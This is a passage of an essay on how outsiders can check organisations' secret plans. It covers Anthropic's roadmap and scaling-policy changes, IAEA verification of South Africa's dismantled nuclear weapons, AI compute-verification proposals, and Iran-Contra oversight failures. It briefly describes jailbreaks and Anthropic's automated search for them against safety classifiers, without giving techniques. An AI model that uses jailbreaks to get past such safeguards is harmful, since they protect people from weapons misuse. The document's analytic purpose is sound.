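The part that Anthropic had hidden turned out to be lawful. Judge William Alsup had already ruled that the company could train its models on books it had bought and scanned, as Ball (2026) explains in *Anthropic Code Crisis Creates Copyright Contradiction*. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over the pirated copies, without admitting infringement, and a court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead*.

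Panama is therefore closer to Ostler's quiet preparations to enter medicine than to its third step, because Anthropic had made no public promise about books. It may have wanted secrecy to keep the price of used books down, to stop competitors from copying the idea, or to avoid headlines about shredding two million books. The quoted line doesn't include a reason, but it shows that someone decided to conceal the project, which outsiders can rarely establish about a company's plans. Nobody outside would have known to ask for it by name. The authors found it because they were suing Anthropic over where its books came from.

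### Goals with dates

Anthropic publishes its roadmap under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a set of voluntary rules for managing the worst risks of its models, first issued in September 2023. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, required the company to keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap covering security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy proposals to governments. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the roadmap's goals as public but "not hard commitments", and says the company "will openly grade" its progress towards them. Anthropic hoped that publishing its goals would make its own departments cooperate, and that other developers would publish theirs.

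Each goal has a target date and a description of what would count as success, and most also come with Anthropic's level of confidence. Anthropic was "highly confident" that it would finish an internal report on how long to keep customers' data, but had only "moderate confidence" in a goal that depended on unsolved research. Five finished goals are too few to check whether Anthropic more often reaches the goals it is more confident about, but outsiders will be able to check this if it keeps publishing goals this way for years.

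When Anthropic completes or substantially changes a goal, it moves the old wording to an archive, along with the date it set the goal. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) contains these five, all set on 19 February 2026.

| Goal | First target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Choose long-shot security projects | 1 April 2026 | Done by 2 April |
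| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Counted as met on 8 July |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October |
| Find jailbreaks better than outsiders do | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October |

The jailbreak goal shows how much an outsider can follow. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic pays members of the public who find one, and in February it set a goal of building an internal method that would match or beat their combined findings. The goal concerned classifiers, programs that screen a model's conversations, and focused on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said it would judge success in a report comparing the two sets of findings.

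It announced success on 19 October. It had built an automated system and compared it with submissions the public had made between 20 April and 11 September, on eight questions for each of three generations of classifiers. The system won 23 of the 24 contests and tied the other, and it took a day or two, while the public had taken weeks or months.

This is an impressive result, and far more informative than a statement that the goal was met. But the archived February wording shows that the goal covered both chemical and biological weapons, while the comparison covered only biological ones. Anthropic also chose, ran and marked the test itself. It has promised a longer account, but on 19 October readers had only its summary.

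Anthropic retired the Constitution goal 18 days after its target date. It had intended to check its training data systematically against Claude's Constitution, a public document describing how it wants the model to behave. It tried this on a sample, found nothing that its other reviews had missed, and stopped doing it routinely. It also tested its arguments for the model's safety "not as extensively as we had intended". Under version 3.0, Anthropic had promised to try not to weaken goals "simply because we are unable to achieve them", and an outsider cannot easily tell whether it retired this goal for that reason. The October roadmap still listed the same measures among those Anthropic expected to have achieved by the time its systems could automate the work of top research teams, possibly in early 2027.

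The goals can also change. In May Anthropic postponed part of its work on long-shot security projects from 15 May to 30 September, explaining that it had moved the staff to more urgent security work. In October it reported that it had "broadly achieved the second goal in full", although "broadly" and "in full" contradict each other. One of the new goals is nearly impossible to miss, because it only requires Anthropic to publish, by 15 January 2027, either a proposal for governments on the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to.

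The public version omits some passages, which Anthropic (2026) says it removes to protect its intellectual property and to avoid helping attackers. Anthropic shows the full roadmap to all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint directors. Many people would therefore see any passage that contradicted the public version, and the policy lets staff report breaches anonymously.

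### The end of the pledge to pause

Version 3.0 also removed Anthropic's promise to stop if its safeguards weren't ready. The previous edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 moved that standard into the column of recommendations for the whole industry.

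Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stopped and the others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful one would lose its chance to do useful safety research. Anthropic admitted that this had not happened yet, but said it wanted to be ready in case it did. It also reported that its thresholds had been hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Longer studies did not prove that the risk was high, and better models came out before the studies were finished.

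Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it clearly leads the field with a highly capable model, it will wait until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its serious competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until it is at least as careful as they are. Anthropic says it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies and will have to use its judgement, and outsiders will find it harder to tell because they know less.

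Critics say that Anthropic benefited from the old promise and then broke it. Some people took jobs there or supported the company partly because they thought it would stop if it had to. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that in October 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode included the new version in a list of Anthropic's actions that he thought hard to reconcile with its reputation. Amodei answered him with a list of sacrifices the company had made, such as delaying its Mythos model and supporting export controls. Zvi agreed that these were sacrifices, but thought that other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them. Zvi's earlier post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the new text "a plan of action, not a set of commitments."

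The old pledge also allowed an exception. If another developer reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own, provided that it acknowledged the danger and lobbied the US government to act. Anthropic can fairly say that it never promised to stop regardless of what others did. But the exception applied only if a competitor had done this or was about to, whereas version 3.0 drops the general promise before any competitor has. Anthropic deserves some credit for announcing the change instead of waiting until the promise became inconvenient.

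In April, after readers complained, Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it chooses (Anthropic, 2026). Any company can do that, so the clarification adds nothing an outsider could check. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4.

Yudkowsky said after the change that he had been right all along to call the policy empty. A reader who wanted to give him credit searched for a written prediction and found none. Someone else remembered him saying it in 2024, in front of about 30 people. The reader replied that people who were there should take this into account, but that it was of little use to anyone else. Companies that claim to have had a plan all along face the same problem.

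### The frontier that Anthropic may have promised not to push

Another argument is about what Anthropic told people in private. Several of them say they understood, in its early years, that it would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor, said in a statement that has since been taken down that he believed this was an explicit policy. Gwern spoke to Amodei in late October 2022 and came away with a more detailed understanding, that Anthropic would train frontier models for safety research but sell access only to second-best ones, and would wait for a competitor to move first. Nishad Singh, a former executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and another early investor, reportedly had the same impression.

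In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and said that the model advanced the frontier. Its later models have regularly advanced it too. Employees who heard the complaint about this replied that not advancing the frontier had been a general priority for a time, but never an explicit commitment.

Anthropic's public statements from the period fit either account. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the company's motto until then as "show, don't tell". That year Anthropic also said that it had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. A company with Gwern's policy would have behaved this way, but so might a company that wasn't ready to sell anything.

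Kaplan's roadmap is evidence that neither side had when the argument began. Leiphone reports that Anthropic intended from the start to train the best base model in the industry for language and code. That is compatible with Gwern's version, which allowed for frontier models inside the company. The long-run aim of building the best coding assistant is harder to reconcile with it, unless Anthropic meant to keep the assistant for its own staff. Leiphone mentions no margin comment about holding back a release to avoid provoking competitors.

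The investors may have remembered a stated preference as a promise. Amodei may have meant what he said and later changed his mind without telling them, or he may have been vaguer than they realised. Nobody has published notes of these conversations. The investor pitches that the authors demanded in 2025 might be better evidence than anyone's memory, if they mention the frontier.

### The two roadmaps compared

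| Question | Roadmap of 2021 | Roadmap of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Existed by its date? | Very probably | Yes, it was public |
| Unaltered? | The other side's lawyers could check | Readers can compare saved copies |
| Followed by the leaders? | Probably, in large part | In part, since priorities moved within months |
| Complete? | Unlikely | No, and Anthropic says so |
| Agrees with public statements? | Yes, but far more specific | Staff can compare the full text with the public one |
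| Carried out? | Largely, on the visible goals | Mostly, by Anthropic's own marking |

For five years nobody outside Anthropic could have answered any of these questions about the 2021 roadmap. The evidence for its date is now that it came out of a lawsuit and that at least half a dozen people, several of them well known, commented on it and could contradict a false date. Unlike Brockman, none of them has explained the comments in public. In a different copyright case, brought by music publishers, Anthropic asked a judge to spare Amodei a deposition, arguing that other employees knew more about the matter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fights to Shield CEO, Piracy Data in AI Copyright Suit* (2025).

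The public roadmap is much easier to check, even in small details. In July Anthropic announced that it had corrected a date in the roadmap from 15 September to 30 September. The version that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 May does have 15 September, so the announcement was accurate. Anthropic keeps the archive itself, but anyone who saved a copy of the page can detect an unannounced change.

Anthropic faces little penalty for missing a goal. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that Anthropic says falling short would "reflect poorly" on it. No regulator or customer can enforce the dates. Embarrassment may be enough to get a report on data retention finished on time, but it probably would not delay a model worth billions of dollars.

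The two documents also differ in subject. Kaplan wrote about what Anthropic wanted to build and in what order, while the Frontier Safety Roadmap is about protecting and testing whatever it builds. Outsiders can learn from the public roadmap that Anthropic plans to monitor its own AI development closely by January 2027, but not which products or abilities it is working towards, or whether it intends to sell its strongest models or keep them. Kaplan's successors would put those plans in a research roadmap today, but Anthropic does not publish one.

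## How inspectors checked South Africa's hidden nuclear weapons programme

South Africa's president chose to disclose its secret nuclear weapons programme, whereas the private plans of OpenAI and Anthropic came out because somebody sued. The country had secretly built and dismantled six nuclear devices, and it announced this in March 1993. It then asked the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear materials, to check its account. By that time the devices no longer existed, and officials had destroyed most of the secret documents about them.

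### A strategy in three phases

South African officials first looked into nuclear explosives in 1969, as a tool for mining, and a minister approved secret research in 1971. The aim changed to weapons during the 1970s, when much of the world was isolating the government over apartheid and Cuban troops were arriving in Angola. Stumpf (1995), who ran the state's Atomic Energy Corporation, describes the three-phase strategy that the head of government approved in April 1978.

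1. South Africa would neither confirm nor deny that it had nuclear weapons.
2. If an enemy threatened its territory, it would consider telling certain powers, such as the United States, in confidence.
3. If they did not step in, it would consider announcing its weapons or exploding one underground as a demonstration.

The later phases depended on events, and by Stumpf's account South Africa never went beyond staying silent. Outsiders could not have distinguished it from a country that had no bomb and was happy to let people wonder whether it did.

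The first device, finished in November 1979, was for demonstration. Five more, which an aircraft could carry, followed between 1982 and 1989, and a seventh was never completed. Stumpf, who has an interest in saying so, insists that nobody meant to use them in battle. Some evidence supports him. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), engineers designed the first device for rapid deployment in an underground test and never converted it into a weapon. In 1987 South Africa went back to inspect two test shafts in the Kalahari desert, which it had abandoned ten years earlier after foreign governments noticed them. Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer who took part in the inspections, adds in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020) that the military requirements did not include the size of the explosion, which commanders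 would need to know to plan an attack.

### Disarming before telling anyone

When F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989, the threat from Angola was receding and he wanted South Africa to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. On 26 February 1990 he confirmed in writing that the devices had to be dismantled. Stumpf chaired the committee that oversaw the work, and a retired academic audited it. The state arms company, Armscor, melted down the uranium and returned the last of it to the Atomic Energy Corporation on the night of 5 September 1991. South Africa had joined the treaty in July. It accepted IAEA inspections on 16 September and submitted an inventory of its nuclear materials and sites on 30 October.

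The inventory listed hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, the material for bombs, but did not mention any bombs. The treaty did not require South Africa to mention them, because it binds a country only from the day it joins. Foreign experts inferred that South Africa had a weapons programme. Demetrius Perricos, a senior inspector, said in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of conversations from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, that the IAEA would have had to raise the matter itself. The country had made far more of this uranium than its research reactor could need. In Pozen's terms the programme was a shallow secret, and inspectors knew roughly what to ask about.

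The first round of inspections nevertheless missed a good deal. Acting on a tip, the inspectors asked in 1992 to see Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari, where they found a corrugated metal building about 20 metres wide. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), their hosts said the air force used it for storage and as a workshop, and the inspectors found no evidence of nuclear testing there. Stumpf later wrote that in 1987 South Africa had put up a corrugated iron shed over one of its two test shafts. This was almost certainly the building the inspectors had entered. South Africa also told them about an abandoned plan for a research reactor near Mosselbay, but did not mention that the reactor might have made plutonium for weapons.

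In September 1992 the IAEA reported no evidence that South Africa's inventory was incomplete. The inventory of materials and sites was almost entirely correct, but the inspectors had not learned what those materials and sites had been for.

On 17 March 1993 de Klerk ordered officials to destroy the programme's documents. They finished on 23 March, and he told parliament about the weapons the next day.

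### Counting the uranium

IAEA member states, especially African ones, wanted to know whether South Africa had kept back any bomb material. All of the country's bomb material came from one pilot plant, which operated, with interruptions, from 1974 to 1990.

Natural uranium is 0.711% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant separates it into a small stream that is rich in uranium-235 and a much larger stream of depleted uranium, called tails. The plant cannot create or destroy uranium-235, so the amounts have to balance:

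uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the enriched uranium + uranium-235 in the tails + losses

An inspector who knows how much uranium-235 went into an enrichment plant and how much was left in the waste can calculate how much the enriched uranium should contain, then compare that with what is in the vault. In 1992 the two figures did not match. The IAEA called this an "apparent discrepancy" and did not publish its size.

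The only available figure for the discrepancy comes from *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (Cochran, 1994). Thomas Cochran, of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, worked it out from a remark Stumpf made in Washington in July 1993. Stumpf said the uncertainty in the calculation was 526 kg of uranium-235, over five times the actual discrepancy. The discrepancy was therefore less than 105 kg, and Cochran guessed that it was more than 88 kg, since otherwise Stumpf would have said six times. The vault seemed to be about 95 kg short, enough for two bombs.

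The most likely explanation was poor bookkeeping. The plant's managers had measured the enriched uranium carefully but barely measured the tails, which were worth little. They had filled the storage cylinders in layers, and the share of uranium-235 had varied between 0.2% and 0.6% over the years. South Africa's best estimate of the average was 0.456%, with a standard error of 0.071 percentage points. On 370,643 kg of tails, that error amounts to 263 kg of uranium-235. Doubling it for 95% confidence gives Stumpf's 526 kg. A very small change in the average would eliminate the shortfall or double it.

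| Average uranium-235 in the tails | Uranium-235 in the tails | Apparent shortfall in the vault |
|---|---|---|
| 0.430% | 1,594 kg | About 190 kg |
| 0.456% (South Africa's estimate) | 1,690 kg | About 95 kg |
| 0.482% | 1,787 kg | None |

Cochran pointed out that a better measurement of the tails could just as easily have increased the shortfall as reduced it. He thought only South Africa knew whether the missing uranium was in the tails or had been hidden.

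The IAEA relied mainly on the plant's records. The rules required South Africa to keep them for only five years, but many dated from the mid-1970s, which Perricos considered lucky. Inspectors made four more visits, questioned officials, and examined particular periods of operation and shutdown in detail. The explanations they obtained substantially reduced the discrepancy.

The team also calculated separately how much bomb material the plant could have made. The plant's records showed how much uranium was fed in and taken out, which parts of the plant were working and, from 1980, how much electricity it used. Technical reports described chemical losses specific to the process. Production also had long gaps, the worst after an accident in August 1979 that kept the plant from delivering highly enriched uranium for almost two years. One inspector remembers reconstructing 15 years of operation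 with hand calculators.

This was only useful if the records were genuine. South Africa would not let them leave the country but allowed the inspectors to take samples. The FBI and agencies in other countries dated the paper and ink, and all the dates were right. The inspector with the calculator had never doubted the records, because he recognised the habits of the people who kept them and thought nobody could have faked those. These checks are strong evidence that the records existed at the time and had not been altered, although the laboratories tested only samples.

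In September 1993 the IAEA found it "reasonable to conclude" that the plant's possible output matched South Africa's declaration. It did not claim that the discrepancy had disappeared, and neither of its reports gives a figure in kilograms. Over the following years inspectors measured small quantities of uranium in thousands of waste drums. According to *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (Albright, 2015), this work slightly increased the declared stock, so the original inventory had not been quite complete.

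Outsiders' estimates also eventually came close to the total. Cochran estimated in 1994 that South Africa had produced the equivalent of 735 kg of 90% enriched uranium, give or take 53 kg. Albright's estimate of 990 kg at an average enrichment of 68% is equivalent to about 750 kg at 90%.

The count also helps show whether South Africa secretly carried out the last phase of its strategy. Some people suspected it of causing a double flash over the South Atlantic on 22 September 1979, which looked like a nuclear test. Stumpf says that the country's monitoring stations detected no fallout, and that the first device did not receive its uranium until November. A test would also have used up a bomb's core, about 55 kg of enriched uranium, but the inspectors found that all the enriched uranium supplied to the weapons programme had been returned.

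### Checking bombs that no longer existed

The inspectors also had to confirm that the devices themselves were gone. This was a new kind of work for the IAEA, whose staff are not supposed to learn how to design nuclear weapons. Kelley was its only employee with the necessary clearance from a nuclear-armed state, and he spent about 30 days on it in the field. Another group of inspectors, including Perricos, spent about four days in a vault full of papers. They were lucky that the engineers had kept important parts from each device, a log book of how they had built it, and handwritten lists of what they had taken out. Most of the parts were numbered, so the inspectors could match them to the lists.

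Nobody had ever listed the parts removed from the demonstration device or the early experimental devices, and nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the programme, because the staff had regarded it as ordinary metal. The IAEA could only say that nothing suggested a substantial amount of these parts or this uranium was missing.

Before the inspectors arrived, an American expert briefed them on what the United States knew. They interviewed the main staff and visited vaults, workshops, a firing range and a disused coal mine that had once held the first device. South Africa granted every request for a visit. It had promised access "anywhere, any time, any place – within reason", which was far more than its agreement with the IAEA required.

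The inspectors then recommended keeping the archive for three months, in case of further questions, and destroying it afterwards. Drawings and parts that revealed the design would have helped anyone who wanted to build a similar bomb. Perricos describes following trucks full of paper into the desert and burning all of it. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, now advises inspectors not to destroy evidence until they have analysed it thoroughly.

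The IAEA concluded that everything it had found was consistent with the programme South Africa had declared. This didn't prove that the declaration was complete, but the uranium count is fairly convincing evidence that it was. Officials could have burned the plans for an eighth device, but building it would have taken about 55 kg of enriched uranium, and the count made it unlikely that this much was missing.

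Iraq shows what happens when the inspected country does not cooperate. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere and question anyone. Iraq's first declaration was a few paragraphs long and covered only what the IAEA already knew. Within weeks inspectors found secret plants and tonnes of undeclared material. That September they raided two office buildings and, after a stand-off of several days in a car park, left with progress reports on the bomb. Iraq then submitted several versions of a "Full, Final and Complete Declaration". In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programme, defected to Jordan, and Iraq handed over a large batch of papers that it had been withholding. Inspectors eventually judged a version of the declaration that ran to hundreds of pages to be largely complete.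 The United States invaded in early 2003, even though inspectors had by then thoroughly documented that Iraq no longer had a nuclear programme.

### What the public never saw

South Africa did not publish how much bomb material it had made. Its officials argued that publishing the figure would not help to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, because the whole stock was in one place. Cochran thought this was a poor reason, since the country had already admitted to having enough for six bombs. In 2024 the enrichment level of the remaining stock was still classified, according to Creamer Media's *South Africa still owns highly enriched uranium, report says*. The IAEA monitors the stock around the clock from Vienna.

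South Africa would not discuss two subjects with the inspectors: its foreign suppliers, who might have faced prosecution for breaking sanctions, and the aircraft and missiles that would have carried the weapons. American officials dealt with the missiles separately, under an agreement between the two governments. Kelley considers these limits reasonable and says they did not hinder the inspection. But they mattered for judging the strategy, because military plans for delivering the weapons would be some of the best evidence of whether anyone had considered using them in battle.

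The invitation also covered only nuclear weapons. *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons* (Heinonen, 2016) points out that South Africa had developed biological weapons too in the 1980s, in violation of a treaty it had ratified. South Africa's account of its nuclear programme was honest and nearly complete, but it did not reveal the biological weapons.

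The IAEA published summaries and kept the detailed findings secret. In Iraq the permanent members of the Security Council had received copies of everything, but in South Africa the director general told the inspectors not to share their records even with their own governments. The IAEA then lost most of the files. Some turned up in 2008, but a clerk destroyed them before anyone could save them. Today the public has the IAEA's conclusions and the memories of a few people who took part, which disagree in places. Kelley writes that he alone examined the weapon designs, while Perricos recalls that South Africa allowed him and one colleague to see the design information. The secrecy was justified at the time, but because of it nobody can now repeat the check.

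Governments have looked for ways to do this work without relying on one trusted engineer. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed "information barriers", machines that would measure a weapon's material and give the inspector a verdict without showing the measurements. They declared the project a success but never used the machines. According to Kelley, this was because the risk of leaking design secrets to inspectors from countries without nuclear weapons was too great.

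### Uranium, chips and intentions

Researchers who design checks on AI draw on nuclear inspection. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of checks for rules on large-scale computing:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that read the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblowers
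- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

Baker and colleagues separate checking that a developer has described its declared computing truthfully from checking that it has no undeclared computing. IAEA staff made the same distinction in the early 1990s, calling the two "correctness" and "completeness". Baker and colleagues also cite nuclear practice to support the idea that inspectors may treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation.

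*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre logs what its chips have done, lets others check the log, and shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden training run. Inspectors did something similar with South Africa's enrichment plant, including checking its electricity records. The South African case suggests that the weak point may be something nobody thought worth measuring. Most of the trouble there came from the tails, the depleted uranium left over from enrichment, and at an AI company it might come from old chips or small experiments.

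These methods can establish what a company has done with its chips, but not what it plans to do, because a plan doesn't use up anything an inspector could count. South Africa's uranium still existed after the country burned its weapons papers, but if Ostler deleted its memo to the board, that would leave no discrepancy elsewhere in the company. The third step of Ostler's plan is to stop selling access, which takes no extra computing power, so its chip logs would balance until the day it happened.

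South Africa had also ended its weapons programme before it let inspectors examine it. An AI company that opened its files to inspectors would probably still be following its plan, and would have more to lose by being honest.

Even in South Africa, the inspectors' access did not establish when the leaders decided to build a weapon. The IAEA and de Klerk date the decision to 1974. An American intelligence report, quoted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, puts the formal start in 1973. Stumpf says the official aim was peaceful until about 1977. The early devices cannot settle the question, because engineers would have done much the same work on a mining explosive as on a bomb.

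## How the United States governs secret operations

South Africa's inspectors studied a programme that had already ended, whereas American law is meant to let elected outsiders see a secret plan before anyone carries it out. The rules apply to covert action, meaning government activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the American role, such as secretly arming a rebel group. The president must first sign a finding, a document stating that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy aims and is important to national security. The president then reports it to one committee in the House of Representatives and one in the Senate, which keep it secret. In exceptional cases the president may tell only eight leaders of Congress, known as the Gang of Eight.

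The legislators who oversee secret operations read plans instead of counting materials, so their experience is closer to what an outsider would face when checking an AI company's plans. Congress made the rules in stages, usually after learning about something too late.

### Who in Congress knew about the atomic bomb

The United States had no such rules during the Second World War. President Franklin Roosevelt ordered work on the atomic bomb to go ahead on 9 October 1941, and more than 100,000 people eventually joined the Manhattan Project, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* (2018). Congress authorised $800 million for it in 1944 without realising, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. Patterson (1945), the under secretary of war, told his superior, Henry Stimson, that the War Department took the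 money from the budget of the Army's engineers and from a fund called "Expediting Production".

Seven of the 531 members of Congress learned about the atomic bomb project, according to *The Shadowy Story of Oppenheimer and Congress* (2024), a transcript of an episode of the podcast The Daily. In February 1944 Stimson told three House leaders: Speaker Sam Rayburn, John McCormack and Joseph Martin. Four senators, Alben Barkley, Wallace White, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges, heard about it that June. A few others knew less. Patterson wrote that officials had mentioned the project "in a general way" to the House subcommittee on military spending, in secret sessions, to explain why they needed such large sums.

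Senator Harry Truman did worse, although he led a committee that investigated waste in military spending. In June 1943 his staff began asking about a huge unexplained plant near Pasco, in Washington State, where the project was going to make plutonium. Stimson telephoned Truman to say that the plant was part of an important secret development, and Truman called off his staff. He tried again in March 1944, and Stimson refused him. Truman learned what the plant was for only after he became president in April 1945. Stimson had told him the truth, but Truman had no way to check it as a senator.

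The Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress, but the Soviet Union had spies inside it, such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, points out that Stalin was better informed about the project than American legislators. He expects something similar if a company develops AI that matches human experts. A few research teams, the company's leaders and some White House officials would know, and China would probably find out by spying, but Congress and the public would not know. The president would hesitate to ask many outside experts whether the system was safe, because each of them might leak.

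The history mostly supports him. Seven legislators did know about the bomb, but they knew far less about it than Fuchs told Moscow. His lesson may apply less well to rival companies, which don't have the Soviet Union's spies. Fuchs and some of the other spies also didn't want one country to have the bomb alone, which telling Congress would not have prevented. That reason for the imbalance may not recur. An AI researcher worried about an employer's plans might well prefer to tell Congress, if someone there were responsible for hearing such concerns.

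### The laws of 1974 and 1980

Congress passed its first rule on covert operations, the Hughes-Ryan Amendment, in 1974, when the press was exposing abuses by the intelligence agencies. It required the president to find that each Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) operation was important to national security. This made it harder for a president to claim that the agency had acted on its own. But the amendment covered only the CIA, and it did not require the president to put this finding in writing. The Senate set up its intelligence committee in 1976, and the House set up its own in 1977.

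The Gang of Eight dates from 1980. That April, American forces tried and failed to rescue hostages from the US embassy in Iran. President Jimmy Carter had not told the intelligence committees beforehand because he feared a leak. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, thought Carter's silence showed distrust and suggested that future presidents tell a smaller group "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know".

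In 1980, Congress passed a law requiring intelligence officials to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", including about important operations they were planning. When vital interests were at stake, the president could limit advance notice to eight people: the chairman and the senior opposition member of each committee, the speaker and the minority leader of the House, and the majority and minority leaders of the Senate. Each party therefore always has four of the eight. The law also allowed for cases in which the president told nobody in advance, as long as the committees were told "in a timely fashion" afterwards. Senator Howard Baker made sure that the law gave Congress no right to approve or reject an operation.

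### Iran-Contra

The Reagan administration broke these rules in 1985, when it began secretly selling missiles to Iran despite its own arms embargo. It hoped the sales would free Americans held hostage in Lebanon. Staff of the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy office, were also secretly arming the contras, rebels in Nicaragua, although Congress had banned military aid to them. The staff later spent some of the profits from the missile sales on the contras.

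In November 1985 the CIA helped Israel ship American-made missiles to Iran without a presidential finding. The agency's chief lawyer, Stanley Sporkin, then drafted a finding that described a plain exchange of arms for hostages and ended by approving what the CIA had already done. President Ronald Reagan signed it on 5 December. John Poindexter, the new national security adviser, later called it a "cover-your-ass" effort by the CIA, in testimony printed by the Los Angeles Times (1987). *Iran-Contra Affair* (1987), the congressional committees' report, says that nobody made a copy of the finding and that the CIA's deputy director could recall no other finding handled this way.

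Reagan's cabinet did not know about the finding. Poindexter briefed the secretary of state, George Shultz, on the day Reagan signed it but did not mention it. Two days later, Reagan's senior advisers argued about whether to continue the sales. Two of those present said nobody mentioned the finding or the November shipment.

In January 1986 the White House wanted a broader finding. A CIA lawyer's first draft contained the usual instruction to report the operation to the intelligence committees. Sporkin bracketed that instruction and wrote an alternative above it so that Reagan could choose. Oliver North, the National Security Council officer who ran the operation, produced a version with only the alternative. Reagan signed a draft on 6 January, not realising that it was only for discussion, and signed the final version on 17 January. The finding, printed in the Los Angeles Times' *Text of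 Reagan ‘Finding’ That OKd Arms Sale* (1987), instructed the CIA director to "refrain from reporting this Finding to the Congress" until Reagan said otherwise, which he had still not done ten months later.

North also had to avoid a separate rule that required the administration to notify Congress of large arms sales. Israel was sending Iran missiles from its own stocks and wanted the United States to replace them. North's notes show a plan to sell Israel the replacements in lots too small to require notification.

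The two findings described much the same policy very differently. The December text was about hostages, while the January text put a more moderate government in Iran first, intelligence second and hostages third. North had left hostages out of his draft of the January text. Sporkin remembered North saying that including them would not "look right", and persuaded the CIA director, William Casey, to put them back. An AI company asked to state its aims formally could also put the most respectable one first.

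Casey agreed to give the Senate committee advance notice whenever an operation was about to supply important military equipment for the first time, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006). He agreed to this months after Reagan signed the January finding, when the committee still didn't know about the missiles for Iran.

### How the torn finding came out

The two operations became public by accident. On 5 October 1986 Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a cargo plane that was carrying supplies to the contras, and the only surviving crew member said he worked for the CIA. On 3 November a Lebanese publication reported the arms sales. On 21 November Reagan told the attorney general, Edwin Meese, to look into the sales.

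That afternoon Poindexter tore up the December finding. *Paul B. Thompson*, a chapter in the final report of Lawrence Walsh, the independent counsel (a court-appointed prosecutor) who investigated the affair, describes the scene. Thompson, the National Security Council's lawyer, had kept the finding in his safe. According to Poindexter, Thompson brought it to him and remarked, "They'll have a field day with this." Poindexter thought the document "politically embarrassing" and put the pieces in a basket of papers for burning. Thompson at first denied knowing of such a finding, but later remembered seeing Poindexter rip up a document.

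But the CIA still had its own draft, and congressional lawyers questioned Thompson about it in April 1987. The draft didn't show whether Reagan had signed the finding, and Reagan's chief of staff, who was at the briefing, couldn't remember. However, Poindexter's notes of the briefing referred to the finding, and somebody had mentioned the signature at a CIA meeting the same day. In May Poindexter admitted destroying the signed finding. He was testifying under immunity, so prosecutors could not use his words against him.

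White House staff had also been deleting messages without knowing that the computer system kept copies for a month or two. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Inquiry Reported Focusing on New Data* (1987) reports that investigators obtained the discs. One of North's messages described in detail how a CIA station chief had helped to supply the contras, although the station chief had told the agency that he played no significant part.

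Investigators learned much of the story this way, but they made prosecution harder and never learned all of it. Appeals courts overturned the convictions of North and Poindexter because their televised testimony to Congress might have influenced witnesses at their trials. The Office of Independent Counsel's *Executive Summary* reports that several officials had held back their notes, some of which prosecutors saw only in 1991 and 1992, too late for most prosecutions. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence later examined six documents from North's trial. Four had apparently never reached the congressional investigators, and the other two had reached them incomplete or in a different form.

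Poindexter failed to destroy the evidence because people in other agencies had kept records that he did not control. At Ostler, everyone who knows about the third step works for the company, and the chief executive could order them all to delete their files.

### The rules since 1991

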